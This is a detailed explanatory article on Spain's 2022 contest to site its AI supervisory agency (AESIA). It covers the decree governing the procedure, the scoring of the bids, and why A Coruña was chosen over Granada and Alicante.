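# The 2022 contest to host Spain's AI supervisory agency and the choice of A Coruña

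## How Spain opened a contest for the agency's seat

The Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) is Spain's supervisory agency for artificial intelligence. Its seat is in A Coruña, a port city in the north-western region of Galicia. The government chose the city through a public contest in the autumn of 2022, before the agency existed. Of the sixteen bids that went forward, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation rated three excellent: those of A Coruña, Alicante and Granada. On 5 December 2022 the Council of Ministers (the Spanish cabinet) chose A Coruña, and Granada challenged the decision in court.

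### What AESIA was to be

Parliament authorised the agency in the 2022 budget law, which empowered the government to propose a further law creating it. *Orden PCM/946/2022, de 3 de octubre* (2022), published in the official state gazette (BOE), gives the Council of Ministers' reason for acting early. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, but it would require every member state to pick a national supervisory authority, and the Spanish government wanted one ready before the duties took effect. The 2022 budget set aside 5 million euros to start the agency, according to the trade outlet eSmartCity.

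In the contest criteria, published as BOE's *Orden TER/948/2022, de 4 de octubre* (2022), officials estimated that AESIA would need about forty public employees at first and at least 400 square metres of space, with room to grow once the European rules applied. They did not expect it to be fully running before June 2023. Its provisional tasks included controlled test environments for AI systems, a voluntary certification scheme, training, and advice to companies and public bodies. The new legislation would add powers to inspect and impose penalties.

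In *Nuevas garantías institucionales frente al avance de la transformación digital*, Domínguez Álvarez (2022) raised two objections to the agency's creation, neither about its seat. He asked why the legislature had not strengthened the existing data protection agency, which already had experience of the work. He also thought a budget law was the wrong place to authorise the new agency, because the Constitutional Court allows budget laws to include other provisions only if they are closely linked to public finances or economic policy.

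The Council of Ministers had to justify the unusual step of choosing a headquarters for an agency that had no founding law. It argued that an early choice would let a hub of AI talent and innovation form around the chosen place, and would help the agency serve the aims of Spain's EU-backed recovery plan, which include social and territorial cohesion.

### The policy of placing state bodies outside Madrid

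The contest grew out of a Council of Ministers agreement of 1 February 2022 to choose the seats of new state bodies by open competition. The press note on that agreement, Ministerio de Política Territorial's *El Gobierno aprueba un acuerdo que regulará el proceso de desconcentración* (2022), cited Germany, Portugal, the Netherlands and Sweden as countries that had dispersed their public bodies, and Galicia and Andalusia as Spanish regions that had done the same. The ministry named unemployment, the local housing market, links to the body's field of work and the number of state institutions already in the region as factors to weigh. Housing and the number of existing institutions were not separate criteria in the AESIA contest.

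The government turned the agreement into law seven weeks later with BOE's *Real Decreto 209/2022, de 22 de marzo* (2022), here Royal Decree 209/2022. Its preamble begins with the point that the Constitution makes Madrid the capital but has no rule on where public bodies must be based. There the government undertook to favour places with high unemployment, take population trends into account and increase the state's presence in regions where it had been weak. It also bound itself, for the first time, to give reasons when it chooses a town for a public institution. Isabel Rodríguez, the Minister of Territorial Policy, called the idea "compartir Estado" (sharing the state).

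The decree is still in use. The government amended it in July 2024, according to BOE's consolidated *Real Decreto 209/2022, de 22 de marzo* (2022). It has since applied the decree to the public health agency, according to BOE's *Orden TMD/1467/2025, de 16 de diciembre* (2025), and to the transport accident investigation authority, whose seat is the subject of BOE's *Acuerdo por el que se determina la sede física de la Autoridad* (2026). The rules described below are those in force in 2022.

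### The procedure, step by step

1. The Council of Ministers opens the contest. It normally does so once the body exists, but it may start earlier if it gives reasons and attaches a memorandum on the body's functions and likely staff.
2. A consultative commission, made up of central government members and chaired by the Minister of Territorial Policy, has one month to draw up the criteria, which then go into the BOE.
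3. Regional parliaments, regional governments and the plenary councils of local authorities have one month to nominate one or more municipalities. They must send a supporting memorandum and a report on how far the place meets the criteria.
4. Bidders may add commitments. Article 6.5 of the decree lists three: a building, which reverts to its owner if the agency stops using it; payment of the costs of moving or setting up the seat; and help for relocated staff and their families. A bidder has to give a date for each commitment and accept liability for the state's set-up or moving costs if it breaks its word.
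5. The ministry responsible for the new body reports on the bids within twenty days. Other institutions may also report if the officials running the file ask them.
6. The commission writes a reasoned opinion on the possible seats. It may consider towns that nobody nominated, though in this contest it chose not to. A cabinet committee on depopulation receives the opinion for information.
7. The Council of Ministers decides, with reasons, within six months of opening the contest.

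After the decision, the ministries sign an agreement with the winning bidder that sets out its commitments. If the bidder fails to meet them, the commission can propose that the Council of Ministers reopen the contest.

The decree contains no scoring formula. The points in the AESIA contest came from the responsible ministry, and no article obliges the commission or the Council of Ministers to follow them.

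The commission has twelve permanent voting members. They are the minister, her secretary of state as vice-chair, the ministry's secretary general for territorial coordination, two representatives of the Ministry of Finance and Civil Service, and one each from Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation; Labour; Ecological Transition; Foreign Affairs; Transport; the Presidency; and Social Rights. The representatives must hold at least the rank of director-general. The ministry responsible for the new body sends an additional member for that contest. The commission decides by simple majority. Regions and municipalities, which were the bidders, have no seat on it.

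Rodríguez convened the commission on 6 April 2022. The members announced that day in Ministerio de Política Territorial's *Isabel Rodríguez* (2022) were senior officials, with Rodríguez as chair. A footnote in the later assessment of the bids instead lists eight other cabinet ministers as the members. The decree supports the April list, since it says that ministers appoint representatives and that only the chair must be a minister.

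The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation was to be AESIA's parent ministry, so it assessed the bids, sat on the commission and, together with the Ministry of Territorial Policy, put the final decision to the cabinet. The decree allows this arrangement, but it meant the commission had no assessment from outside the government to compare with the ministry's.

### Timetable and bids

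The Council of Ministers opened the contest on 13 September 2022 and declared it urgent on 27 September. The commission settled the criteria two days later, and the BOE published them in an order on 5 October. In that order, the government gave three reasons for the urgency: the budget law provided for promoting the agency's creation during 2022, European obligations were approaching, and the chosen town would need time to prepare. The economic ministry gave different reasons in its assessment of the bids, writing that AESIA had drawn attention as the first body to go through the procedure and that the government was about to declare the space agency's contest urgent too.

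Declaring the procedure urgent halves its deadlines. The bidding window is exempt only if the declaration comes while the window is open, and here it came about a week before the window opened. Read literally, the decree would have given bidders roughly two weeks, but the commission gave them a full month. That month ended on a Saturday, so bidding closed on Monday 7 November, the date given in the Ministerio de Política Territorial's *Éxito y gran acogida” del procedimiento para determinar las sedes* (2022).

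Fourteen bids had arrived by then, and two more came in after midnight. All sixteen appear in BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022), which contains the cabinet's decision, the commission's opinion and the ministry's assessment. Five regions had two candidates each:

- Andalusia: Granada and Jerez de la Frontera
- Castile and León: Salamanca and Segovia
- Catalonia: Barcelona and Sant Cugat del Vallès
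- Galicia: A Coruña and Ourense
- Valencian Community: Alicante and Onda

The other six were Gijón, Guadalajara, Leganés, Palma, the island of Tenerife and Zaragoza. Leganés lies in the Madrid region, which the decree does not exclude. If a region had more than one candidate, the criteria required its government to rank them in any letter of support.

The late bids came from Onda and Sant Cugat. Early on 8 November, officials from both town halls told the Ministry of Territorial Policy that technical faults outside their control had stopped them from filing. The commission's secretariat asked the state's digital administration service, which runs the ministry's online filing system, and the service could not rule out a fault. On 14 November the commission voted unanimously to admit both bids, because the towns had provided evidence that they tried to file in time and nobody could be certain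 that the system had worked. Admitting the bids did not affect the result, because neither town reached the top grade.

The secretariat asked the economic ministry for its assessment on 8 November and received it on 22 November, within the shortened deadline. On 5 December the commission approved its opinion and the Council of Ministers adopted the recommendation, 83 days after opening the contest. The commission's vote was unanimous, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial's *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla* (2022).

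That day's cabinet meeting also chose Seville as the seat of the future Spanish Space Agency, again on a unanimous recommendation. The Council of Ministers had started that procedure on 27 September under the same decree, and the call for bids appeared in the BOE on 5 October, the same day as AESIA's and with the same general criteria. The space agency was to be larger, with about sixty staff and close to 3,000 square metres, according to BOE's *Orden TER/947/2022, de 4 de octubre* (2022). Its contest drew 21 bids, and Jerez, Ourense and Tenerife competed for both agencies. The choice of Seville also led to a court case, brought by the region of Aragon before the Supreme Court (BOE, 2023).

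### Criteria and points

The criteria of 5 October did not include weights, and critics of the decision later attacked this omission. The government published the weights with the decision, in the ministry's assessment. They cover 21 criteria in four groups.

| Group | Criteria, with maximum points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| General elements | Social and territorial cohesion 3; better public services 3; unemployment 3; depopulation 3 | 12 |
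| The agency's needs | Building of at least 400 square metres 6; equipment 3 | 9 |
| The locality | Transport 9; AI teaching and research at universities 9; AI-related business 6; publications 3; international links 3; critical mass of technology firms 3; technology firms working on AI 3; other firms using AI 3; public initiatives 3; research groups in related fields 3; language-processing research 3 | 48 |
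| The bidder's offers | Article 6.5 commitments 9; building and equipment made available 3; regional government's support 3; forecast of economic and social impact 3 | 18 |
| All groups | | 87 |

Each bid had to offer a building of at least 400 square metres, and this was the only criterion that could exclude a bid. Under the decree a building is optional, and the commission had called it a priority in the October criteria. The ministry read the minimum as a condition that every bid had to meet before it could be scored.

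Assessors marked each item from 0 to 3. A bid got 0 if it did not mention the item, 1 if it mentioned it without data, 2 if it met the criterion and 3 if it met it excellently. Larger headings combined several items (transport covered air, rail and road, at 3 points each), so the 87-point total came from 29 items of equal weight. Scores depended on how well a bid documented the city as well as on the city itself, so a city with a busy AI sector could still score 1 if its bid described the sector without figures.

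The ministry then divided the range into five equal bands of 17.4 points:

- up to 17.4: not valid
- 17.4 to 34.8: valid
- 34.8 to 52.2: good
- 52.2 to 69.6: very good
- 69.6 to 87: excellent

Every bid received full marks for public services and road access because the ministry saw no fair way to tell the candidates apart on either. This gave each bid 6 points and left 81 to compete for. A bid that met all the other criteria without excelling at any would have scored 60, in the "very good" band. With whole-number marks, the excellence band began at 70, so such a bid would have needed ten top marks to reach it. Two bids within the excellence band could be up to 17 points apart.

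### What the weights imply

Cohesion, unemployment and depopulation, the main aims in the decree's preamble, accounted for 9 points on which bids could differ, about a tenth of the total. The group of criteria on locality, which included transport links, universities and firms, accounted for 48 points, or 55 per cent.

At least at the stage where the ministry awarded points, need was neither enough to win nor necessary for a high score. A town with full marks in every group except locality, where it had only the 3 points for roads that everyone received, would have scored 42, in the "good" band. A prosperous city with no points for cohesion, unemployment or depopulation could still have scored 78, well inside the excellence band.

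The scoring favoured places that already had an AI sector, which is hard to reconcile with a policy meant to steer public institutions towards areas with high unemployment and a shrinking population. There is a case for this weighting, since AESIA had to recruit specialists and the decree's principles include fit with the body's field of work as well as territorial balance. Premises also carried more weight than cohesion, unemployment and depopulation combined, with a maximum of 15 points against 9, because the building and its equipment were scored under both the agency's needs and the bidder's offers.

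## The case for A Coruña

### The council vote of 21 October 2022

A Coruña's city council nominated the city at an urgent session on 21 October 2022, sixteen days after the criteria appeared in the BOE. All 25 members present voted in favour: nine Socialists, nine members of the conservative Partido Popular (PP), three from the local left-wing group Marea Atlántica, two from the Bloque Nacionalista Galego (BNG) and two independents, according to the Concello da Coruña's *Extracto do Pleno extraordinario e urxente do 21.10.2022* (2022).

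In a short resolution, the council nominated the city, offered the Article 6.5 commitments without giving figures, asked the Xunta (Galicia's regional government) to endorse the bid, and left the remaining steps to the Socialist mayor, Inés Rey.

Her spokesman, José Manuel Lage, presented the bid in the debate, which is minuted in Concello da Coruña's *Sesión extraordinaria e urxente do Excelentísimo Concello Pleno* (2022). He said that A Coruña had 1,307 of Galicia's 2,233 computer engineering students, and that the city and its surroundings had 49.2 per cent of the region's technology firms. On depopulation, he pointed out that deaths had exceeded births in A Coruña and thirty municipalities around it in the previous year. He aimed much of the speech at the Xunta, which the PP governed. It had not yet committed to any Galician city, and Lage wanted it to name A Coruña as its first choice.

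The other speakers agreed that A Coruña should have the agency. Their complaints were about how Rey's government had handled the bid.

- Miguel Lorenzo (PP) said that Granada had declared its interest on 25 April and presented its bid in Madrid on 29 May. According to him, the Socialists had refused only days earlier to pass a declaration of support that his group proposed. He also asked why they had not agreed on one candidate, since Socialist mayors governed both A Coruña and Santiago de Compostela, which wanted the agency too.
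- María García (Marea Atlántica) said the city had 55 per cent of Galicia's technology jobs, but that the local government had not tried to bring businesses and other local groups behind the bid. She compared Galicia unfavourably with two regions where governments had backed a city run by their opponents: the Valencian Community, with Alicante, and Andalusia, with Granada.
- Francisco Jorquera (BNG) feared that several Galician bids would weaken one another. He criticised the Xunta for leaving its choice to a panel of experts whose names and criteria he did not know.
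- Isabel Faraldo (independent) said that notice of the session had reached her at 15:23 the previous day, and that the city had wasted seventeen days while others got ahead.

The second independent, Mónica Martínez, voted in favour without speaking. Lage replied that Rey had long been in talks with the Xunta, businesses and the university, though he declined to say when or with whom. Lorenzo said Rey had also met the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and told him she wanted the agency for A Coruña.

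### The Xunta's endorsement and the other supporters

At the time of the vote, three Galician cities were competing for the agency: A Coruña, Ourense and Santiago. The experts advising the Xunta came from the Nodo galicIA, an AI network linking the Xunta, the region's three public universities and private partners. On 3 November, four days before bidding closed, the Xunta's cabinet declared its support for A Coruña, according to the commission's opinion, published in the BOE.

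Santiago did not bid in the end, but Ourense did, so the Xunta had to rank Ourense and A Coruña in any letter of support. Neither the commission nor the economic ministry mentioned in their published reasons on A Coruña where the Xunta had placed Ourense.

With this endorsement, a PP government was backing a Socialist mayor. Lage had said beforehand that such a choice would deserve no credit, because the PP governed none of Galicia's cities and so had no candidate city of its own.

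By December, 92 companies and other organisations also backed the bid, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial, which counted 298 for Seville's bid for the space agency. The commission named a few of A Coruña's supporters, including the University of Amsterdam, Britain's National Institute for Health Research and the optics company Zeiss. García's complaint about missing support was therefore out of date by the time the commission decided, at least in number of backers.

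### What the city offered

The commission listed the city's pledges with their amounts:

- a building of 1,961 square metres on a plot of 554 square metres, with the rooms adapted and equipped for the agency
- a municipal welcome office for arriving staff
- health supplements of up to 2,200 euros per family for dental care, 250 for eye care, 1,500 for ear, nose and throat care, and 4,800 for illness
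- housing aid covering up to 60 per cent of the interest on a home purchase, or up to 500 euros for rent
- up to 500 euros per child for nursery school, and study grants of up to 550 euros for primary, secondary and university education
- Galician language courses, with conversation groups, reading clubs and cultural activities

The building was nearly five times the required minimum size. The list of aid for staff was long, but the amounts were modest. The four health supplements add up to 8,750 euros per family, so if all forty of the agency's first employees had moved to the city and claimed the maximum once, the total would have been 350,000 euros. It is unclear from the published list whether the amounts were yearly or one-off, or whether the rent aid was monthly. AESIA had no existing workforce to transfer, so the aid could matter only to people it recruited from elsewhere.

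The building, which the commission did not name, was La Terraza, a landmark in the Méndez Núñez gardens in the city centre. Lage named it in the council debate, and the city later made it available to AESIA under an agreement on the commitments from the contest. He described it as ready for use but "moi infrautilizado" (very underused). The public broadcaster RTVE already occupied it, and Lage promised that the city would help RTVE find other premises. He also offered additional space in the Cidade das TIC, a technology business hub that the city was promoting.

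### The government's reasons

The commission's first argument was territorial balance. It wrote that A Coruña and Galicia as a whole had fewer state bodies than their population and social weight warranted, and that the state should correct this. Galicia was also poorer than Spain as a whole, with an average net income of 11,453 euros per person against 12,269, a difference of nearly 7 per cent.

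Population was the next reason. Government projections put Galicia among three regions where more than 30 per cent of people would be over 65 by 2035. The commission called Galicia the most rural region in Spain, with only 31 per cent of its inhabitants in towns of more than 20,000 people. It also said that ageing was twice as fast in the countryside. New public jobs, direct and indirect, would help the region keep people.

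The commission also saw advantages in Galicia's location and language. Galicia and northern Portugal already cooperate as a "Euroregion", and AESIA could serve as a cross-border laboratory for supervising AI, with shared test environments and an Iberian hub to attract researchers. Galicia has its own official language besides Spanish, so it could host projects from a state programme for language technology. The universities of A Coruña and Santiago both had established research groups in that field.

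The University of A Coruña was the only general university in Spain to combine a computing degree in all five specialisms with a degree in data science and engineering and a degree in AI. It shared the AI degree with Galicia's other two public universities. It had carried out 74 AI-related projects since 2012, and the commission listed ten research groups. The commission also counted 103 local technology firms working with AI, and named large companies that used it, including the clothing group Inditex and the bank Abanca. High-speed rail and the airports of Galicia and Porto served the city.

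Together, these reasons formed an argument that A Coruña could serve both aims of the policy. The region had a case for more state investment, and the city had the graduates, researchers and firms that a technical supervisor would need nearby. A poorer town without a computing faculty could have argued only that it needed the investment.

### Evidence about Galicia and evidence about the city

Much of the evidence describes Galicia, or other places in it, and would have supported any bid from the region.

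| Subject | Evidence about A Coruña | Evidence about Galicia or beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial balance | Too few state bodies, without a count | Too few state bodies, without a count; income below average |
| Population | None | Ageing, rural settlement, few large towns |
| Universities | Degrees, 74 projects, ten research groups | Research institutes of the University of Santiago |
| Technology firms | 731 firms with 5,507 workers; 103 firms working with AI | 2,897 firms with 18,984 workers |
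| Publications | None | 5,957 scientific publications in 2020; 5.5 per cent of Spanish patents |
| Public initiatives | None named | Galicia's AI strategy, its technology agency, 30 laws and regulations |

Regional figures are relevant to territorial balance, because the decree's aim there is regional. They are weaker evidence on population, because forty jobs in a port city would do little directly for inland villages and Ourense could have cited the same projections.

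The ministry's evidence fit least well under the criteria that concern the locality. The ministry rated A Coruña excellent for publications on the basis of Galicia's scientific output in every field, not only AI. It also rated the city excellent for public initiatives, although that criterion concerns the locality's main institutions and the initiatives the ministry named were regional. It once called the bid Galicia's.

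The figures for firms vary with the area counted. The commission put the city's share at about 25 per cent of Galicia's technology firms and 29 per cent of their workers. Lage's figure of 49.2 per cent of firms also covered the surrounding area. García said the city alone had 55 per cent of the jobs, nearly double the commission's figure. It is also unclear whether the 103 firms working with AI were in the municipality or the metropolitan area, because the passage mentions both.

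In its detailed reasons, the commission wrote that the member companies and organisations of two digital innovation hubs employ 120,000 people, a tenth of all jobs in Galicia. In its summary, it made the much larger claim that the hubs "generate" those jobs.

The evidence about the university is the strongest, because the degrees, the projects and most of the research groups belong to an institution in the city.

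### Weaknesses that the official texts admit

Unemployment in A Coruña was 10.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2022, below the national rate of 12.67 per cent. The ministry noted this and added that the bid contained no data showing how the agency would reduce unemployment. It still rated the criterion as met "de forma óptima" (optimally), though a claim without data earned only 1 out of 3 on the ministry's own scale. The commission corrected the rating and wrote that A Coruña scored lower on this criterion than other candidates.

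Even so, in the passage on cohesion, the commission cited unemployment to support its choice, writing that the figures confirmed an imbalance between the national situation and the area around the agency. The only figures it gave show lower unemployment in the city than in Spain as a whole. Its argument about income and its claim that there were too few state bodies do not have this problem, but it added both under the cohesion criterion, where the ministry had based its rating on cooperation with Portugal and on language.

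The city did not offer to pay the costs of setting up the agency, one of the three Article 6.5 commitments. The ministry and the commission both acknowledged this. The ministry rated the commitments as a whole "muy positiva", and the commission raised the rating to "excelente" without citing any further pledge.

The bid also gave only totals for the agency's impact, not a detailed forecast, including more than 90 million euros in investment and funding, 1,300 jobs, 150 research projects and eight patents. The published reasons give no method or period for these numbers. The missing analysis matters because 1,300 jobs would be more than thirty for every employee the agency was expected to start with.

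In the published report, the ministry described A Coruña's performance on each criterion in words and gave no marks, so readers cannot work out how many points the city lost for these gaps. Whether the gaps should have changed the result became part of the later dispute.

### The decision of 5 December 2022

The Council of Ministers adopted the commission's unanimous recommendation without adding its own reasoning. It found A Coruña the best fit "por los motivos expuestos" (for the reasons set out) in the commission's opinion.

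The government presented the result as a success for its policy of dispersing public bodies. The Ministerio de Política Territorial announced the choice as an investment in Galicia's future and said that the agency would attract skilled workers and help fight depopulation. It also said that Spain would be the first country in the European Union with an agency of this kind. The ministry wrote mostly about Galicia and little about the city. It did not quote Rey or the Xunta, though both had asked for this result.

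### What became of the pledges

The city and the state took eighteen months to formalize the main pledge. On 17 June 2024 the city's executive board approved a text regulating the commitments from the contest, according to Concello da Coruña (2024). Rey and José Luis Escrivá, then the minister for digital transformation, signed the agreement on La Terraza the next day.

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024) announced that AESIA would have the building free of charge for four years. The city would carry out the necessary building works, starting within weeks, while the agency would fit out the rooms and pay for utilities. The city's bid had offered to both adapt and equip the rooms, so AESIA took on part of the work the city had promised to do.

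The agency's first employees worked from home. In January 2025 the city granted AESIA free use of part of the Casa de Veeduría, another building in the centre (Concello da Coruña 2025). Staff moved into the first floor in February, and the agency's governing council met there in person for the first time on 14 February. Lage had called La Terraza ready for use in 2022, but it needed a full refurbishment, and AESIA (2025) described the Casa de Veeduría offices as temporary until that work was finished.

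Panorama Audiovisual (2025) reported that RTVE had been in La Terraza for forty years and planned to move to about 710 square metres in the city's post office building. RTVE expected to begin work there in October 2026 and start operating there in January 2028, so it would still have been using La Terraza throughout 2026. If AESIA's four years run from the signing of the agreement, they end in June 2028, about five months after RTVE's planned departure. An extension would solve the problem, but the 2024 announcement did not mention one.

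Neither the 2024 announcement nor AESIA's February 2025 statement mentions the welcome office or the health, housing and education grants promised to staff, and it is unclear whether any employee has received this help.

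## The case for Granada, Alicante and the other cities

### Granada's need and its university

Of the three finalists, Granada, in the southern region of Andalusia, had the strongest case based on economic need. The economic ministry's assessment, published in the official state gazette (BOE), put unemployment in the province at 22.55 per cent, the highest of any Spanish province. The rate in the city was 25.7 per cent, more than twice A Coruña's. Average income in the province was 10,463 euros per person, about 15 per cent below the national average, while Galicia's was 7 per cent below.

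The evidence on depopulation was less direct because, as in Galicia, it concerned the villages around the city more than the city that would get the jobs. Eighteen municipalities in the province were at severe risk of losing their population, and 82 per cent of the province's inhabitants lived on a third of its land. Unemployment, by contrast, was even higher in the city than in the province.

Granada could also claim expertise in AI. Its university had taught the subject since 1985 and had more than 185 researchers in the field, about half of them doctoral students. Between 1990 and 2022 its researchers produced 3,498 publications, which other researchers cited 87,041 times. In October 2022, eleven days before the city registered its bid, *US News* ranked the university 33rd in the world for AI and third in Europe. No other Spanish university made the list. The Andalusian government said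 the university ranked fifth in the world for AI research, and the ministry mentioned a fourth place from 2017, based on citations. These positions come from different rankings, but they all support the claim that Granada was a leading centre of AI research in Spain.

The business figures are harder to accept. The province had 874 technology firms at the end of 2021, up from 638 in 2015. The ministry reported 5,700 workers in the whole technology sector in one passage and more than 5,000 jobs at firms active in AI in another, which would leave hardly any technology work outside AI. The bid also included a forecast that AESIA would raise the province's economic output by 4 per cent and create about 10,000 jobs within five years. This forecast was far bolder than A Coruña's and amounts to 250 jobs for each of the agency's forty initial employees.

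### Granada's backers and its offer

The Andalusian government endorsed Granada on 7 June 2022, three months before the contest opened and almost five months before the Xunta backed A Coruña. The PP governed the region, while Granada's mayor, Francisco Cuenca, was a Socialist. The *Acuerdo de 7 de junio de 2022, del Consejo de Gobierno* (Boletín Oficial de la Junta de Andalucía, 2022), which also endorsed Seville for the space agency, based its support for Granada on the local AI sector and did not mention unemployment. It cited AI Lab Granada, a research centre that the region and the university had set up with Indra, Google Cloud and Nvidia. It also cited the university's work on law, ethics and AI with the governing council of the Spanish judiciary, which would have been useful experience for a supervisory agency.

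Local support came through the Pacto por Granada, an alliance of public bodies, employers and unions. The Ayuntamiento de Granada (the city council) described a meeting that autumn at which the following spoke for the bid:

- the mayor and the president of the provincial council
- the rector of the university, Pilar Aranda
- the regional government's delegate in Granada
- the central government's sub-delegate in the province, Inmaculada López Calahorro
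- a representative of the chamber of commerce and the employers' confederation
- the local leaders of the unions UGT and CCOO

López Calahorro's presence was unusual, since she represented the government that would choose the winner. Aranda added that Ceuta and Melilla, the two Spanish cities on the North African coast, supported Granada. Cuenca called this unity an advantage that no other candidate could match. Several speakers presented Granada as the candidate of all Andalusia. The regional government did endorse it, but Jerez de la Frontera, another Andalusian city, also entered the contest.

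The university was closely involved in the bid. On 13 October Aranda and Cuenca presented the project to the heads of its faculties and research units and asked for contributions, according to the Universidad de Granada's *Presentación a la comunidad UGR de la candidatura de Granada* (2022). Francisco Herrera, a professor of AI and the city's councillor for science, also took part. The health technology park, a local technology association and the chamber of commerce helped the city and the university prepare the proposal, according to DaSCI's *Granada candidate to be AESIA headquarters* (2022). After registering the bid on 4 November, the city asked residents to sign in support of it.

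Granada offered the former hospital of Nuestra Señora de la Salud, a city-owned building of 1,074 square metres. It promised to hand the building over within six months so that the agency could open in June 2023. It also offered up to 1.3 million euros for building work, equipment, training and help for new staff. This included 150,000 euros to furnish forty workstations, 200,000 for equipment to run pilot projects and 100,000 for a relocation agency to help employees find homes and schools. The city expected the ministry to pay employees' moving costs and any compensation.

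### Alicante's case

Alicante, a port on the Mediterranean coast, launched its bid on 4 November with the same kind of cross-party support. Hall (2022) reported in the *Euro Weekly News* that the Socialist president of the Valencian region, Ximo Puig, appeared with two PP politicians, Mayor Luis Barcala and the president of the provincial council, Carlos Mazón. Puig called Alicante the most "solvent, solid and powerful" option and said that AESIA would have a new building on Quay 5 of the port.

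Alicante could point to both need and expertise, though less of each than Granada. Unemployment was 19.37 per cent, but the ministry did not specify whether this was for the city or the province. The province also had a net loss of 5,067 scientists and other professionals in 2021. Alicante argued that the agency would strengthen the Mediterranean coast as a counterweight to a Spain organised around Madrid.

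Alicante's best-known research asset was ELLIS Alicante, part of a European network of AI research centres. The network's 29 other units were in fourteen European countries and Israel, at institutions including Cambridge, Oxford and ETH Zürich. The University of Alicante had started Spain's first robotics degree in 2015 and was planning one in AI. Its researchers had produced 378 publications on AI in ten years. The city had 148 AI firms and the province had at least 228. The airport had 172 routes, 149 of them international.

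Some of the business evidence was weaker. To show the strength of the sector, the ministry cited the Valencian Community's 10.6 per cent share of Spanish AI firms in 2018, but the province of Alicante had only 2.8 per cent. The figure of 1,371 firms using AI outside the technology sector was an estimate, equal to 5 per cent of all firms in the city. Alicante also forecast that digitalisation stimulated by AESIA would create 33,250 additional jobs by 2035.

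The building had 1,090 square metres, 926 of them usable, and room for 85 to 90 people. It stood in a complex with 190 parking spaces and a restaurant. AESIA could have stayed for 25 years, and the Valencian government would have paid the rent, maintenance, cleaning and energy bills throughout. A Coruña's 2024 agreement, by comparison, ran for four years and did not cover utilities.

### How the ministry graded Granada and Alicante

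The ministry gave Granada and Alicante equally high grades on eight criteria: transport, universities, AI-related business, publications, international links, critical mass of technology firms, technology firms working on AI, and the building and equipment offered. Their assessments differ on nine others.

| Criterion | Granada | Alicante |
|---|---|---|
| Social and territorial cohesion | Excellent | Very positive |
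| Unemployment | Excellent | Very positive |
| Depopulation | Excellent | Very positive |
| Building of at least 400 square metres | No grade stated | Excellent |
| Equipment | Very positive | Top grade |
| Other firms using AI | No grade stated | Excellent |
| Public initiatives | No grade stated | Very positive |
| Research groups in related fields | No grade stated | Very positive |
| Article 6.5 commitments | Excellent | Very positive |

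For three more criteria (language-processing research, regional government support, and forecast economic and social impact), the ministry listed evidence for both cities but graded neither. It did note that both bids contained a full impact analysis, which A Coruña's lacked.

Where both cities received a grade, Granada did better than Alicante on all three measures of need and on the Article 6.5 commitments, and worse only on equipment. The ministry did not explain why it rated Alicante's commitments lower. It described the two cities' help for staff in the same words, as mainly guidance and advice, so the difference probably came from the building or the money.

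The ministry stated no grade for Granada on research groups in related fields or on public initiatives, but this does not necessarily mean it rated the city low. The research criterion names quantum computing, cybersecurity, machine learning, deep learning, big data and blockchain, and the ministry listed thirteen laboratories at the University of Granada that together covered all these fields. It rated Alicante "very positive" on the same criterion, while complaining that its bid had no detailed list of such groups. On public initiatives, the ministry named thirteen programmes and centres in Granada, most of them local.

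Cities could also receive the same grade despite large differences. Granada and Alicante both received an excellent rating for transport, although Granada's airport served nine destinations and the ministry counted Málaga's airport, 130 kilometres away, in its favour. When Granada bid for the public health agency in 2026, it came second overall but received a low mark for connections and mobility, according to Europa Press's *Granada, segunda ciudad mejor valorada para la Agencia de Salud Pública* (2026).

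### The three finalists compared

| | A Coruña | Alicante | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 10.9% (city) | 19.37% (area not specified) | 25.7% (city); 22.55% (province) |
| Building | 1,961 m² | 1,090 m² | 1,074 m² |
| Money offered | Grants for staff; no set-up costs | Rent and running costs for 25 years; no total published | Up to 1.3 million euros for set-up, staff support and training |
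| Research evidence | 74 AI projects since 2012; ten research groups | 378 AI publications in ten years; 21 research groups; ELLIS unit | 3,498 AI publications, 1990–2022; more than 185 researchers; 13 laboratories |

A Coruña was ahead only on building size. All three buildings were more than twice the required minimum, so the extra space would have mattered only if the agency grew well beyond forty people.

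The research figures are not directly comparable. Granada's publications cover 33 years and Alicante's cover ten, or about 106 a year against 38. Granada's papers also had more citations on average, 25 against 8, but the older ones had more time to collect them. For A Coruña, the ministry gave a count of projects but not of the university's AI publications, so its assessment cannot be used to compare the publication output of all three.

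The financial offers are also hard to rank. Granada named a maximum sum, most of it for setting up the agency. Alicante promised to cover costs whose total would depend on rents and energy prices over 25 years. A Coruña's grants would have gone to employees and saved the state little.

### The other thirteen bids

The published assessment contains individual reports only on the three bids in the excellence band. The ministry did not release grades or reasons for the other thirteen, or say which of the four lower bands each fell into. Most of what is known about the arguments for those bids comes from regional governments and the local press.

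Barcelona's city council unanimously backed the bid in an urgent motion, according to Salir por Barcelona's *Barcelona aspires to be the headquarters of the Spanish Agency*. The best evidence of the city's strength in AI is the province's share of Spanish AI firms, which was 23.7 per cent in 2018, more than eight times Alicante's, according to the ministry's report on Alicante. Barcelona still missed the top band.

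**Leganés.** The Madrid regional government announced its support for the town's bid on 7 November, the deadline. The Comunidad de Madrid (2022) cited the Carlos III University, 280 hectares of science and business parks, and an AI business cluster based in the town. It also claimed that 67 per cent of the Spanish companies using or supplying AI were in the Madrid region. The ministry's report on Alicante put Madrid's share at 24.3 per cent, but counted only firms that described AI as their business. Citing a strong concentration of firms around the capital was awkward in a contest meant to move institutions away from it, but Leganés's own memorandum promised territorial cohesion.

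**Palma.** The Balearic government argued that the agency would help diversify the islands' economy and attract skilled workers. Mallorca Global Mag reported that the government cited more than fifteen AI research teams, led by the local university, and over 500 publications. That is more than the 378 publications for which the ministry praised the University of Alicante, but the Balearic figure has no stated time period. The government was also planning a centre for AI and supercomputing, and the islands were due to host the governance council of Gaia-X, a European data-sharing project.

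The Balearic president, Francina Armengol, presented Palma's bid in person to Carme Artigas, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and Madrid's regional minister for digitalisation did the same for Leganés. Artigas's department then assessed all sixteen bids, and her private office was one of two offices that agreed the marking scale.

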